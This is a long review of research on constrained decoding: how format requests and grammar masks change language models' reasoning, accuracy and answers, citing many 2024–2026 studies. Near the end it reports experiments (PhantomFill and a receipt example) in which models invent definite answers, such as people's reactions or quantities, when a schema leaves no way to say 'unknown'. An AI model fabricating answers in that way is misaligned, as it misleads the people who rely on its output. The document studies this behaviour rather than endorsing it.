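Asking a model for a specific format tends to change how much it writes. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of replies to the same questions, one in prose and one formatted. The formatted reply was shorter 71 percent of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers were most likely to go from right to wrong when the formatted reply was much shorter or longer than the prose one, and least likely when the length barely changed.

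Of the questions that models got right in prose, they got 24.1 percent wrong when asked to use a required format and 25.9 percent wrong when the software also applied a mask. Some of these answers would have changed on a second prose run too, because the models sampled their tokens at random. But the two figures are close enough to show that the mask didn't cause most of the changes.

If models reason less when they have to format their answers at the same time, separating the two tasks should help. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, the model answered in prose without being told about any format, and a second call put the answer into the required form. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In the second, they turned on thinking, so the model wrote a reasoning trace before its visible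 reply. This improved accuracy in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

With thinking turned on, the prompt still asked for the format from the start, but only about 3 percent or fewer of the sentences in the models' traces mentioned formats. So a format request doesn't seem to harm reasoning just by being in the prompt, but it does when the model can reason only in the formatted reply.

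For writing, by contrast, Qwen3-8B's quality score fell by 13.7 points when Lee and colleagues asked for LaTeX. The score was still 10.1 points lower when they removed the markup before judging. Having the model write first and format in a second call recovered much of this loss, but letting it think before answering didn't reliably help. A model can solve a logic puzzle in its reasoning trace before it formats the answer, but it still has to write an essay in the required format.

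Three newer closed models did no worse on average when asked for a format than when answering in prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether training on formatted output explained the difference, because the providers don't disclose how they trained the models.

A required field can even improve reasoning. On the logic puzzles, 16 percent of Olmo 3.1 32B's prose replies were guesses with no working. A format with a reasoning field forced the model to write something in that field, and most of the format's apparent gains on the puzzles disappeared when Lee and colleagues left out the guesses.

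GPT-5.4 nano is also the clearest case of a mask doing harm. On MATH-500, asking for XML lowered its score by 2.7 points, while asking for XML and applying the mask lowered it by 59.4. Its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Under a JSON mask it did slightly better than in prose. GPT-5 nano got 86.7 percent right with the same XML prompt and mask, so the grammar didn't make the problems unsolvable. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training on structured output concentrated on JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars.

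### A proof that masking cannot hurt

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?*, go further and offer a proof that a suitable mask never lowers accuracy. They fix the prompt and the model's existing reasoning, and consider only the final answer. The proof uses the formula that Reddy and colleagues derived for whole texts, in which masking divides a valid text's probability by the product of its feasible masses. No feasible mass can be greater than 1, so if the grammar allows the correct answer, masking cannot lower that answer's probability. Masking raises the probability whenever it removes a token that the model might have chosen at some step in writing the answer.

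This is compatible with the finding that hard masking distorts the probabilities of valid texts, as the yes/no question shows. Suppose the correct answer to that question is "no".

| Method | Probability of "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, longer replies count as wrong | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Hard masking | 40% | 60% |
| Exact conditioning | 86% | 14% |

Hard masking makes the correct reply eleven times as likely as before, as the proof requires, even though it reverses the ranking of the two replies. The proof compares the first two rows, where invalid replies count as wrong, so almost any valid answer is an improvement. For someone who can ask again until the model gives a valid reply, the relevant comparison is between the last two rows, where hard masking cuts accuracy by more than half.

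The guarantee therefore depends on how the grader treats replies that break the format. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their software can't extract it. This seems harsh in one case they discuss, where some models write correct JSON but wrap it in a Markdown code fence, a pair of markers that many programs accept and strip off. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that if such replies counted as correct, a mask that forbids the fence would remove correct answers, and the proof would no longer apply.

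Whether answers inside code fences count as correct can determine whether a mask appears to raise or lower accuracy. In an invented example, a model gives the correct answer inside a code fence in 60 percent of its replies. It writes bare JSON in the other 40 percent, with the correct answer in 5 percent of all replies and a wrong one in 35 percent. A mask that forces bare JSON gives an accuracy of 5/40, or 12.5 percent. That is higher than the unmasked accuracy of 5 percent if fenced answers count as wrong, but lower than the 65 percent if they count as correct.

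Nguyen and colleagues hold the reasoning fixed, but the arithmetic also works for a whole reply, including its reasoning, because hard masking never lowers the probability of any valid text. A mask can therefore reduce a model's score only by ruling out replies that the grader would have marked correct. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues measured a small loss from masking while Nguyen and colleagues measured none. Only 55.7 percent of the unmasked replies in Lee and colleagues' experiments were valid, but the lenient grader also gave credit for correct answers in invalid replies. A grader that rejected invalid replies could not have scored the unmasked models above 55.7 percent, and would probably have scored them far lower.

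### What different masks gain

Nguyen and colleagues tested their argument on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They separated three kinds of constraint. A format constraint enforces only the structure, such as JSON with a text field for the answer. A validity constraint also limits what the answer can be, for example to exactly four letters on the Last Letter task. A reasoning constraint dictates part of the working.

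Format constraints raised scores substantially when a model otherwise ignored the format, but hardly at all when it already complied. With both the reasoning and the answer inside JSON, constraints raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on Last Letter from 23.1 to 86.7 percent, while Qwen3-8B stayed at 75.6 percent. These gains are weak evidence about reasoning, because a model can score badly when the grader can't parse its replies. Gemma 2 9B scored zero on GSM8K without a mask because the grader could parse only 0.2 percent of its replies, and it scored 86.7 with format and validity constraints together.

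No format constraint lowered an average score on Last Letter or on a harder version with eight names, but Nguyen and colleagues' test setup made that outcome almost certain. The software always picked the most likely token. If the model's unmasked reply is valid, the mask allows every token in it, and each is still the most likely choice, so the reply doesn't change. The mask can alter only replies that break the format, which the grader had already marked wrong in the unmasked runs.

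Validity constraints gave more consistent gains. The largest, 17.4 points, came from Llama 3 8B on Last Letter, when the model reasoned freely and the mask applied only to the final answer. In one example, a model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". With a mask that allowed only four-letter answers, it produced "oyaa". In another, the mask led the model to write "hene" instead of "h e n e". Nguyen and colleagues argue that the mask does more than clean up the format, since the model has to choose different tokens that still agree with its reasoning. But in these examples the reasoning was already correct, and the mask fixed only the last step.

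For some models, the layout of the reply mattered more than the mask. With both constraints in force, Llama 3 8B answered 2.0 percent of the Last Letter questions correctly when it had to reason inside JSON and 71.0 percent when it could reason in prose first. Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON, scoring 79.6 percent compared with 76.4 percent when it could reason in prose first. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the prompt, as do Lee and colleagues.

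To test a reasoning constraint, they forced each model to begin with "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.5. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, three models improved by 1 to 2.4 points, while Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 62.2 to 55.6 percent. Scores varied by several points between runs, so neither the gains nor the loss is well established.

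Nguyen and colleagues did ban the correct answer in a smaller experiment. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but masked both labels and allowed only a short list of substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 percentage points, with Qwen3.5-4B dropping from 94.6 to 85.8 percent. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the mask removes the word the model would have used to answer correctly. Most of the time the models still chose a substitute with the right meaning, so masking the labels usually didn't change their judgement of the film.

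### Small models and heavy schemas

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) reports much larger losses in models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. He gave three models, with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other the software enforced a schema with room only for the answer. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 61.5 to 100 percent but lowered the share with the correct answer from 19.7 to 11.0 percent.

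These figures fit the proof better than they first appear to, because the 19.7 percent includes correct answers inside broken JSON. If only valid replies count, the score without enforcement was 12.0 percent, and the fall to 11.0 with enforcement is within the margin of error. A program reading the output would have received about as many correct answers it could use either way, but with enforcement it would also have received many more wrong answers in valid JSON.

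A second test is much harder to reconcile with the proof. Ray asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Accuracy was 91.5 percent with a format request and 48.0 percent with an enforced schema, though every reply was valid in both conditions. A mask that allows every valid reply should have had nothing to remove, so the two conditions should have given similar results.

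Something besides the removal of invalid JSON must have changed the answers. The prompts or settings may have differed, or the grammar may have been stricter than the validity check, for instance by fixing the order of the fields or the spacing between them. In 102 of the 104 errors under the schema, only the meeting's length was wrong. One error turned a 30-minute meeting into a 180-minute one. This pattern looks more like a fault in how the software handled that field than a general loss of reasoning. Ray also found that enforcement improved the accuracy of one model, SmolLM2, and that this model's results changed with the serving software.

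Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, measured how much asking for a format, with no grammar mask, can lower a model's accuracy. His main JSON prompt was long and asked for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, checked steps and a final answer. To test whether the length of the instructions caused the drop, he wrote a control prompt that asked for the same content in prose. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7 percent with a simple prompt, 80.7 with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5 with JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3, 53.7 and 34.3.

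Haiku's score fell because it tended to write long solutions, and 49 percent of its JSON replies hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, the score recovered to 84.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini's replies never hit the original limit, and raising it barely helped. Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's capacity when the model has little to spare, but this is a hypothesis because the experiments don't look inside the models.

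Scores depended heavily on the schema's design. With a light schema containing a single reasoning field, Haiku did at least as well as in prose, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' results for the same model. GPT-4o scored 58.7 percent with the light schema and 17.0 percent with one that allowed only an answer. The most restrictive interface, which forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer as a function call, cut its score from 60 to 10 percent because the model wrote no working before it answered.

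Fan expected stronger models to have capacity to spare for formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent whether it answered in prose or JSON, which seems to support this. But two later reruns of the heavy JSON prompt gave 60 and 63 percent, compared with 93 in the original batch of that experiment. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, since the other conditions stayed the same, but the result is still too unstable to show that strong models are unaffected. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on 133 AIME problems, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance.

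Other research finds that required formats often have no effect on reasoning. Fan cites a 2026 study in which Yuan and colleagues used causal inference to separate the format's effect from other influences, and found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. Similarly, in Fan's own results for easy problems, JSON changed GSM8K scores by no more than 4 points. Lee and colleagues found no significant effect in 33 of their 72 combinations. Losses seem to occur mostly on hard problems, in weaker models and with formats that leave little room to work through the problem.

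### How much of the loss is due to masking?

Lee and colleagues provide the best estimate of the mask's effect because they changed only the mask. It accounted for 1.6 points of an average loss of about 5.5, a little under a third. Their figure applies to open models with up to 32 billion parameters and to a grader that accepts correct answers in any format. When the output goes to a program that can't read invalid output, a well-built mask should do no harm and usually helps.

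A badly matched mask can do much more damage, as GPT-5.4 nano's collapse in XML shows. But most of the loss that people attribute to constrained decoding appears before any mask has acted. Asking for a format leads the model to write a different and usually shorter solution, without a mask suppressing the longer one. In the terms used earlier, this is shaping, and it comes mostly from the prompt.

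The estimate also depends on the prompt having asked for the format first. A model told to write JSON already gives high probability to braces and field names, so the mask removes less. Lee and colleagues excluded the condition with a mask but no request for the format because its output was incoherent. The yes/no question is closer to that excluded condition, because its mask forbids nine-tenths of what the model was about to write. The damage in such a case could be much larger than 1.6 points.

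## What happens when the mask falls on the reasoning itself?

Most of the masks described so far restrict punctuation, field names or a final answer. A mask can also restrict a model's written reasoning, where forbidding a token matters more because later steps use that text. To multiply 17 by 24, a model might write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68". Later forward passes can then use both results to get the sum. If the mask allows only the final number, the model has to do all the multiplication in the few passes that produce its digits. It can hold intermediate results in its hidden states during a pass, but the fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute in each one.

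### What a fixed number of layers can work out

In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) turned this into a theorem about models that may give only short answers. The theorem compares a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a circuit, which is a network of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output. The gates here are threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length.

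The proof has three steps:

1. Earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a TC0 circuit can do everything a transformer does in one forward pass. The number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so the circuit's depth doesn't either.
2. If the grammar allows only a finite set of outputs, one of them is the longest. Call its length N tokens. The model then runs at most N forward passes, whatever the question. The mask itself adds almost nothing to the computation in each pass.
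3. Stacking N circuits of depth C gives one circuit of depth N × C. This is still a fixed number, so the masked model can solve only problems in TC0.

Deciding whether one point on a map of one-way streets can be reached from another is probably not in TC0. The answer is a single yes or no, but the route may pass through any number of junctions. The problem is among the hardest in NL, the class of problems a computer could solve with very little memory if it always guessed correctly. If TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NL, which most theorists doubt. If the theorists are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for maps of every size while restricted to "yes" or "no".

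Letting the model write intermediate tokens removes this limit. At each step, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads a symbol, writes a symbol, moves along its tape and changes its internal state. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a suitable transformer can imitate this process by writing one token per step to record what the machine did. Later passes use these records to work out what is on the tape. On the street map, the model could list each junction it reaches until it finds the destination or runs out of streets.

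Banerjee and colleagues then proved that this still works under a mask if the grammar allows a stretch of such records before the answer. The transformer's whole output already fits this larger grammar, so the mask changes nothing. The limit therefore comes from how short the output is. A model that obeyed an instruction to answer in one word would face the same limit without a mask.

The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary JSON with a reasoning field, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, because a text field can be any length, which makes the set of valid outputs infinite. The argument about room to write suggests that such a format loses no computing power in principle if the reasoning field comes before the answer.

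The theorem also concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that a model will fail on a map with ten junctions. It doesn't imply that a real model will use extra room well either, because the transformer that imitates a Turing machine was constructed mathematically, not trained. Developers usually cap a reply at a few thousand tokens, which makes the set of possible outputs finite even without a grammar. The theorem then covers free reasoning too, although a few thousand tokens of reasoning help with many problems.

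### Reasoning inside a grammar

In practice, some grammars that leave room for reasoning don't reduce accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues had three models translate 203 logic puzzles into formulas for a theorem prover. The prover's grammar allows comments, so the models could reason in words under the mask. Llama 3.1 8B was correct on 39.4 percent of the puzzles with the mask and 32.0 percent when it reasoned without the mask. The other two models also did better with the mask, mainly because many of their unmasked formulas didn't run.

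Results from Reddy and colleagues look much worse for masks. On the competition problems in MATH500, they required JSON with a list of steps followed by an answer, so the mask applied to the reasoning as well as the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The fourth column comes from a separate comparison that counted an answer only if it was in valid JSON.

| Model | Prose | JSON request | JSON request, valid replies only | Request and mask |
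|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

Adding the mask to the request lowered scores by 9.4 to 27.6 points, and Reddy and colleagues conclude that the mask causes most of the damage. Lee and colleagues, in *The Format Tax*, had reported an average drop of only 1.6 points from the mask.

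The fourth column suggests what happened, assuming that it used much the same prompt as the third. Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly 71.2 percent of the time when asked for JSON, but only 40.4 percent of its replies were both correct and valid. With the mask, accuracy was 43.6 percent, so a program that rejects invalid JSON would have lost nothing by using it. But the mask recovered very few of the correct answers in invalid replies. If those replies had been sound solutions with a comma missing near the end, the mask would have repaired them, and accuracy would have risen towards 71 percent.

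So on many problems the model found the answer when it could stray from the format, but failed when it couldn't. It may have needed to write ordinary prose before or instead of the JSON. The mask may also have interfered with the formulas, because LaTeX uses many backslashes and JSON treats the backslash as a special character. Either way, a reasoning field gave these models less usable room to reason than the theory would allow.

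### Masking one of two languages

A mask that forbids a language limits the words a model can use but not the length of its reasoning. Some models trained on both Chinese and English switch between them while reasoning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The model mixed languages in 77.4 percent of its replies to MATH500 problems given in Chinese, with about seven switches per problem on average, but in only 0.6 percent of its replies to English prompts.

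Many switches were short. For example, the model would end a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero with the English word "undefined", which is a single token. The Chinese equivalents take two tokens and are more ambiguous, since one can also mean "meaningless" and the other "not yet defined". The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division", and sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck.

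Li and colleagues then masked every English token outside mathematical expressions, so the model had to reason in Chinese. Accuracy fell from 90.6 to 85.0 percent, a net loss of about 28 problems out of 500. A drop that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0017). The software always picked the most likely token, so the mask should not have changed replies that contained no English. The loss therefore came from the roughly 390 replies that had mixed languages.

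The same mask had the opposite effect on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The model did better when restricted to Chinese than when free to mix languages. Li and colleagues suggest that its training data contained this kind of problem mostly in Chinese, but that it still switched to English by default.

It isn't clear that losing English caused the drop on MATH500. A hard mask can stop the model mid-phrase and make it continue with words it had assigned low probability, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might lower scores. DeepSeek-R1, another bilingual reasoning model, provides some independent evidence that restricting language can itself lower performance. Its developers rewarded it during training for keeping to one language, and its performance also fell, even without a mask.

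To find out which language switches mattered, Li and colleagues applied the mask at one position at a time. They either blocked a switch the model was about to make or forced one it wasn't going to make, then let it finish freely and compared its final answer with the one it gave otherwise. Of 2,670 switches tested on Gaokao Cloze, 382 turned a wrong answer into a correct one, 268 did the reverse and 2,020 made no difference. So in about a quarter of cases, the language used at one position decided whether the final answer was correct.

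This may partly reflect how fragile the solutions were, since any small disturbance could tip a borderline solution either way. Helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones by more than 40 percent, which fragility alone wouldn't explain. But the switches may come mostly from a few hard problems that each contributed several.

Li and colleagues also trained a probe, a small network that reads another network's hidden states, to predict whether a switch would help. During generation, the software blocked switches the probe classified as harmful and forced those it classified as beneficial. Accuracy rose by 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze and 1.62 points on MATH500, averaged over five random divisions of the problems into training and test sets.

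These gains are weak evidence that the probe had learned when to switch. Each Gaokao test set contained only about 24 problems, so 2.92 points is less than one problem per set, and the gain had a standard deviation of 2.12 points across divisions. Li and colleagues also scored the probe's decisions directly, adding a point for each right intervention and subtracting one for each wrong one. On Gaokao Cloze, the average score per decision was practically zero (0.00014).

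### Masks that improve reasoning

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) report the clearest gains from restricting a model's reasoning. They masked writing systems instead of languages, because English and French share many tokens, while Latin and Arabic letters never occur in the same token. They masked only the reasoning trace and left the answer unrestricted. They tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, written in English and translated into five other languages.

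When the prompt was in Hindi, restricting the reasoning to Latin script raised accuracy to between 44 and 115 percent above its unmasked level. Restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters also raised accuracy for Arabic and Japanese prompts. For all three languages, accuracy was lowest when the mask allowed only the prompt's own script. For English, French and Chinese prompts, restricting the reasoning to the prompt's script made little difference, and forcing it into another script lowered accuracy.

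Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a technique called the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last layer's hidden states into token scores. The logit lens does the same for earlier layers, showing which token would score highest at each one. With Hindi prompts, the top token in most layers of the 70-billion-parameter model was in Latin script. Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, appeared only in the last few layers. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common in both the hidden layers and the written reasoning.

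This makes it plausible that a mask allowing only Devanagari works against what the network is already computing. But the evidence is about scripts. A top-ranked Latin-script token at a middle layer doesn't show that the network has formed an English sentence, let alone the next step of the argument. The matching trends also cover only seven levels of difficulty, and a third factor could cause both.

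### Forbidding a single word

Software can also change how long a model reasons by blocking a single token. Reasoning models mark the end of their reasoning with a special token, then write the answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, in which the software suppresses this token and adds the word "Wait". The model then continues reasoning, often by checking what it has written. On the 2024 AIME, budget forcing raised their model's score from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of only two problems out of 30. Because budget forcing combines a mask with an inserted word, this result doesn't show what the mask would do alone.

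*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) tested the opposite intervention, NoWait, which bans words such as "wait" and "hmm" throughout the reasoning. Across five model families, it shortened reasoning traces by 27 to 51 percent with little loss of accuracy. The two results are compatible, because some of a model's rechecks can be useful even if most aren't.

In budget forcing, the model was about to finish when the software added a word expressing doubt, so it is hard to describe the method as releasing a thought that the model was holding back. The model's hidden states might have contained some sign of an error, but the text that found and corrected the error came from forward passes that would otherwise not have run. NoWait can't settle whether a banned "wait" would have expressed an existing doubt, but its much shorter traces show that banning these words removes much of the reasoning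 that usually follows them.

### Reasoning first and masking afterwards

If masks do most harm while a model is reasoning, software can leave the reasoning unmasked and apply the grammar later. *CRANE* describes a method of the same name in which the model begins without a mask. The prompt includes an instruction to put formulas between double angle brackets, with examples. The software starts applying the grammar when the opening brackets appear and stops when the closing brackets appear. The model can open and close brackets several times, so the mask also covers formulas it writes while reasoning.

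Banerjee and colleagues tested this on school math problems that use variables instead of numbers, so each answer is a formula. The table shows the percentage of correct formulas for four of their nine models.

| Model | No reasoning, no mask | No reasoning, mask | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
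| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

When the prompt asked for the formula alone, there was little reasoning for the mask to disrupt, and it changed accuracy by −1 to +5 points across the nine models. Letting the models reason freely helped eight of the nine, and CRANE then added 2 to 10 points.

Part of CRANE's advantage comes from preventing invalid formulas. This can't explain all of it for the DeepSeek model, whose accuracy rose by 10 points while its share of valid formulas rose by only 5. The mask also restricted formulas to variables that appear in the problem, which may have kept some intermediate steps correct. A mask on part of the reasoning can therefore help when it rules out mistakes and leaves the prose unconstrained.

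CRANE depends on the model to write the opening brackets. Reddy and colleagues also object that it does not help when the output has to follow the format from its first token, as a call to another program often does, because this leaves no place for free reasoning. Their method, draft-conditioned decoding, uses two passes. The model first writes a draft without a mask, which the software adds to the prompt. The same model or a smaller one then writes the structured answer under a mask, and only this answer goes to the program.

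The method beat direct masking for all six models on MATH500. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 43.6 to 52.8 percent, and Llama 3.2 1B from 6.0 to 19.8. On the easier school problems in GSM8K, the 1B model went from 15.2 to 39.0 percent and Qwen2.5 14B from 86.4 to 95.2. Two passes give a model more tokens, so Reddy and colleagues also compared the methods on three models using the same total number of tokens for each method. Drafting still scored 3.4 to 9.4 points higher.

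They attribute the improvement to feasible mass, the probability that the model gives to permitted tokens. With a draft in the prompt, the model gives more probability to valid JSON, so the mask removes less. Feasible mass did rise for all six models, but their results don't support this as the main explanation. The 1B model had by far the largest rise, from 0.46 to 0.82, but gained only 6 points of accuracy in that comparison. Qwen2.5 3B had the smallest rise, from 0.70 to 0.74, and gained 11.4 points. A simpler explanation is that the draft contains the worked solution, so the second pass mostly has to copy it.

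Even copying an answer from the draft often goes wrong. Among the four models for which Reddy and colleagues report this, the second pass kept between 73 and 84 percent of the drafts' correct answers and corrected no more than 3.3 percent of the wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B did better when allowed longer drafts. It scored 28.6 percent with direct masking, 29.2 percent with drafts of up to 256 tokens and 34.8 percent with drafts of up to 1,024.

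In one test, masking only the final answer also lowered the score. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.2 percent on MATH500 when its answers were unmasked, and 51.2 percent when it reasoned freely but answered under a mask. Using its reasoning as a draft for a second pass brought the score back to 62.6 percent. Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence for separating the two stages completely. But the second pass used a different model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which may simply be better at writing JSON.

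### Was the blocked reasoning already there?

In nearly all of these experiments, the mask allowed the correct answer. The JSON grammar allowed the right number in the answer field, and the Chinese-only mask allowed both the number and an explanation in Chinese. When Qwen2.5 7B solved a problem in prose but failed it under the JSON mask, the mask had steered it away from the text it would have used to reach a solution, though it could still have stated one.

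The Hindi results suggest that a mask shapes reasoning rather than censoring it. Restricting the script raised accuracy by up to a factor of two. If the mask only hid reasoning that the network had already completed, it could make that reasoning harder to read but couldn't make it correct more often. The single-position tests on Gaokao Cloze also support shaping. The model could write anything after the one masked position, including any solution it had already formed, but in about a quarter of the cases its final answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

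Censoring remains a plausible description over shorter spans of text. When the mask blocks "undefined" at the end of a Chinese sentence, the network has already given that word a high score and may well represent the concept too. It can usually express the same concept with the next-best word. It does lose the particular text that would have followed "undefined", but that text did not exist yet.

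## Is an answer forced by a mask the model's own answer?

Besides removing words, a mask makes the model produce words it had rated unlikely. In the yes/no example, the model put 90 percent of its probability on openings such as "It" and "Unclear", but the software returned "yes" or "no" every time. Someone who reads "yes" will normally take it as the model's answer.

Whether a forced answer is the model's own depends on what the model would otherwise have written. Suppose a mask permits only "yes" or "no" in response to "Do I need a visa?" If the model would have written "You do", then "yes" gives the same answer. If it would have written "Usually, but not for short stays", then "yes" is a poor approximation because it drops the exception. If it would have written "I can't tell without knowing your nationality", neither permitted word matches what it would have said. The masked model can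 return "yes" 60 percent of the time in all three cases, so that rate alone doesn't show which case applies.

### Option letters and written answers

Multiple-choice tests provide the most direct evidence. Researchers often score a model on whichever option letter has the highest probability of being the first token of its reply, ignoring all other tokens. A mask that allowed only those letters would give the same answer if the software always picked the most likely token.

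In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared this letter with the same model's freely written answer. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 survey questions about public issues. For Llama 2, the letter differed from the written answer 66.2 percent of the time in the smallest model and 13.3 percent in the largest. Refusals accounted for many of the mismatches, but far from all.

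On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0 to 51.4 percent. The smallest Llama 2 had the highest rate, but its accuracy differed only between 41.0 percent for written answers and 34.9 percent for letters. Many of the mismatches must have been between two wrong answers or have cancelled each other out. A total score can therefore look fairly stable even when half of the individual answers change.

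Some of the letters had nothing to do with the question. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the top letter for the largest Llama 2 was C about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. In other cases the letter is an ordinary word. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which starts with "A" but chooses C. Written answers were also more robust to reordered options and reworded questions, according to *Look at the Text* (2024).

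Researchers still use first-token scoring. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which compares models' simulated survey answers across countries, keeps only the option letters among the 20 most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If no usable letter appears, the method assigns equal probability to every option, so a model that was about to write something else looks the same as one that gives the options equal probability.

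### Opinion questionnaires

The same problem affects research on models' political views. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers that used the test on language models. Ten used prompts that pressed the model to pick one of the four answers. Such a prompt is a weaker constraint than a mask, because the model can still respond with something other than the four answers.

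Without that pressure, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked an option, and even the model that did so most often picked one for only about three-quarters of the propositions. Of the 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Two versions of GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers when the prompt claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job. A mask that allowed only the listed options would have made both versions pick one for all 62 propositions.

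Answers obtained by pressure were also unstable. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Small changes of this kind produced contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions. When asked to write something like a blog post instead, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction, which suggests that at least one of the two formats pushes models towards a particular answer whatever the topic. The comparison doesn't show what the models would have written without pressure, because the blog prompts also demanded a clear stance.

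Röttger and colleagues conclude that if a model wouldn't take a side by default, the side it takes under pressure reveals little about the model. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a practical way to compare millions of replies, and cites research in which models leaned the same way across different questionnaires. The two positions can be reconciled, because an average over 62 forced answers can show a general leaning even when many of the individual answers are useless. In Röttger and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the same quarter of the political map under all ten wordings of the prompt, although their exact positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

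### Forms with no place for "unknown"

Outside research, models face forced choices mostly when filling in forms. In *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence*, Lijin gives the example of someone submitting a photo of an elephant to software that extracts data from receipts. If the schema requires a shop name, a date and a total, every valid reply describes a receipt. Lijin works for Boundary, a company that develops an open-source alternative to masking. In his other example, GPT-5.2 recorded the quantity of bananas on a real receipt as 1 under an enforced schema and correctly as 0.46 without one. The schema allowed 0.46, so the error wasn't caused by a missing option. The prompts also differed, as only the one for the second run asked the model to explain its reasoning.

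In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested the effect of missing options more carefully. He showed 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people were reacting. The models couldn't know, so any definite answer was invented. They answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in each field, or in JSON that required a definite value. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction, as a percentage of 40 or more responses.

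| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |

When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 almost always wrote that it had no evidence. When the form gave it no way to say so, it always invented a reaction. It stopped doing this when "insufficient evidence" was added to the form. Telling it not to infer people's feelings, without changing the form, made no difference in a smaller test of ten replies.

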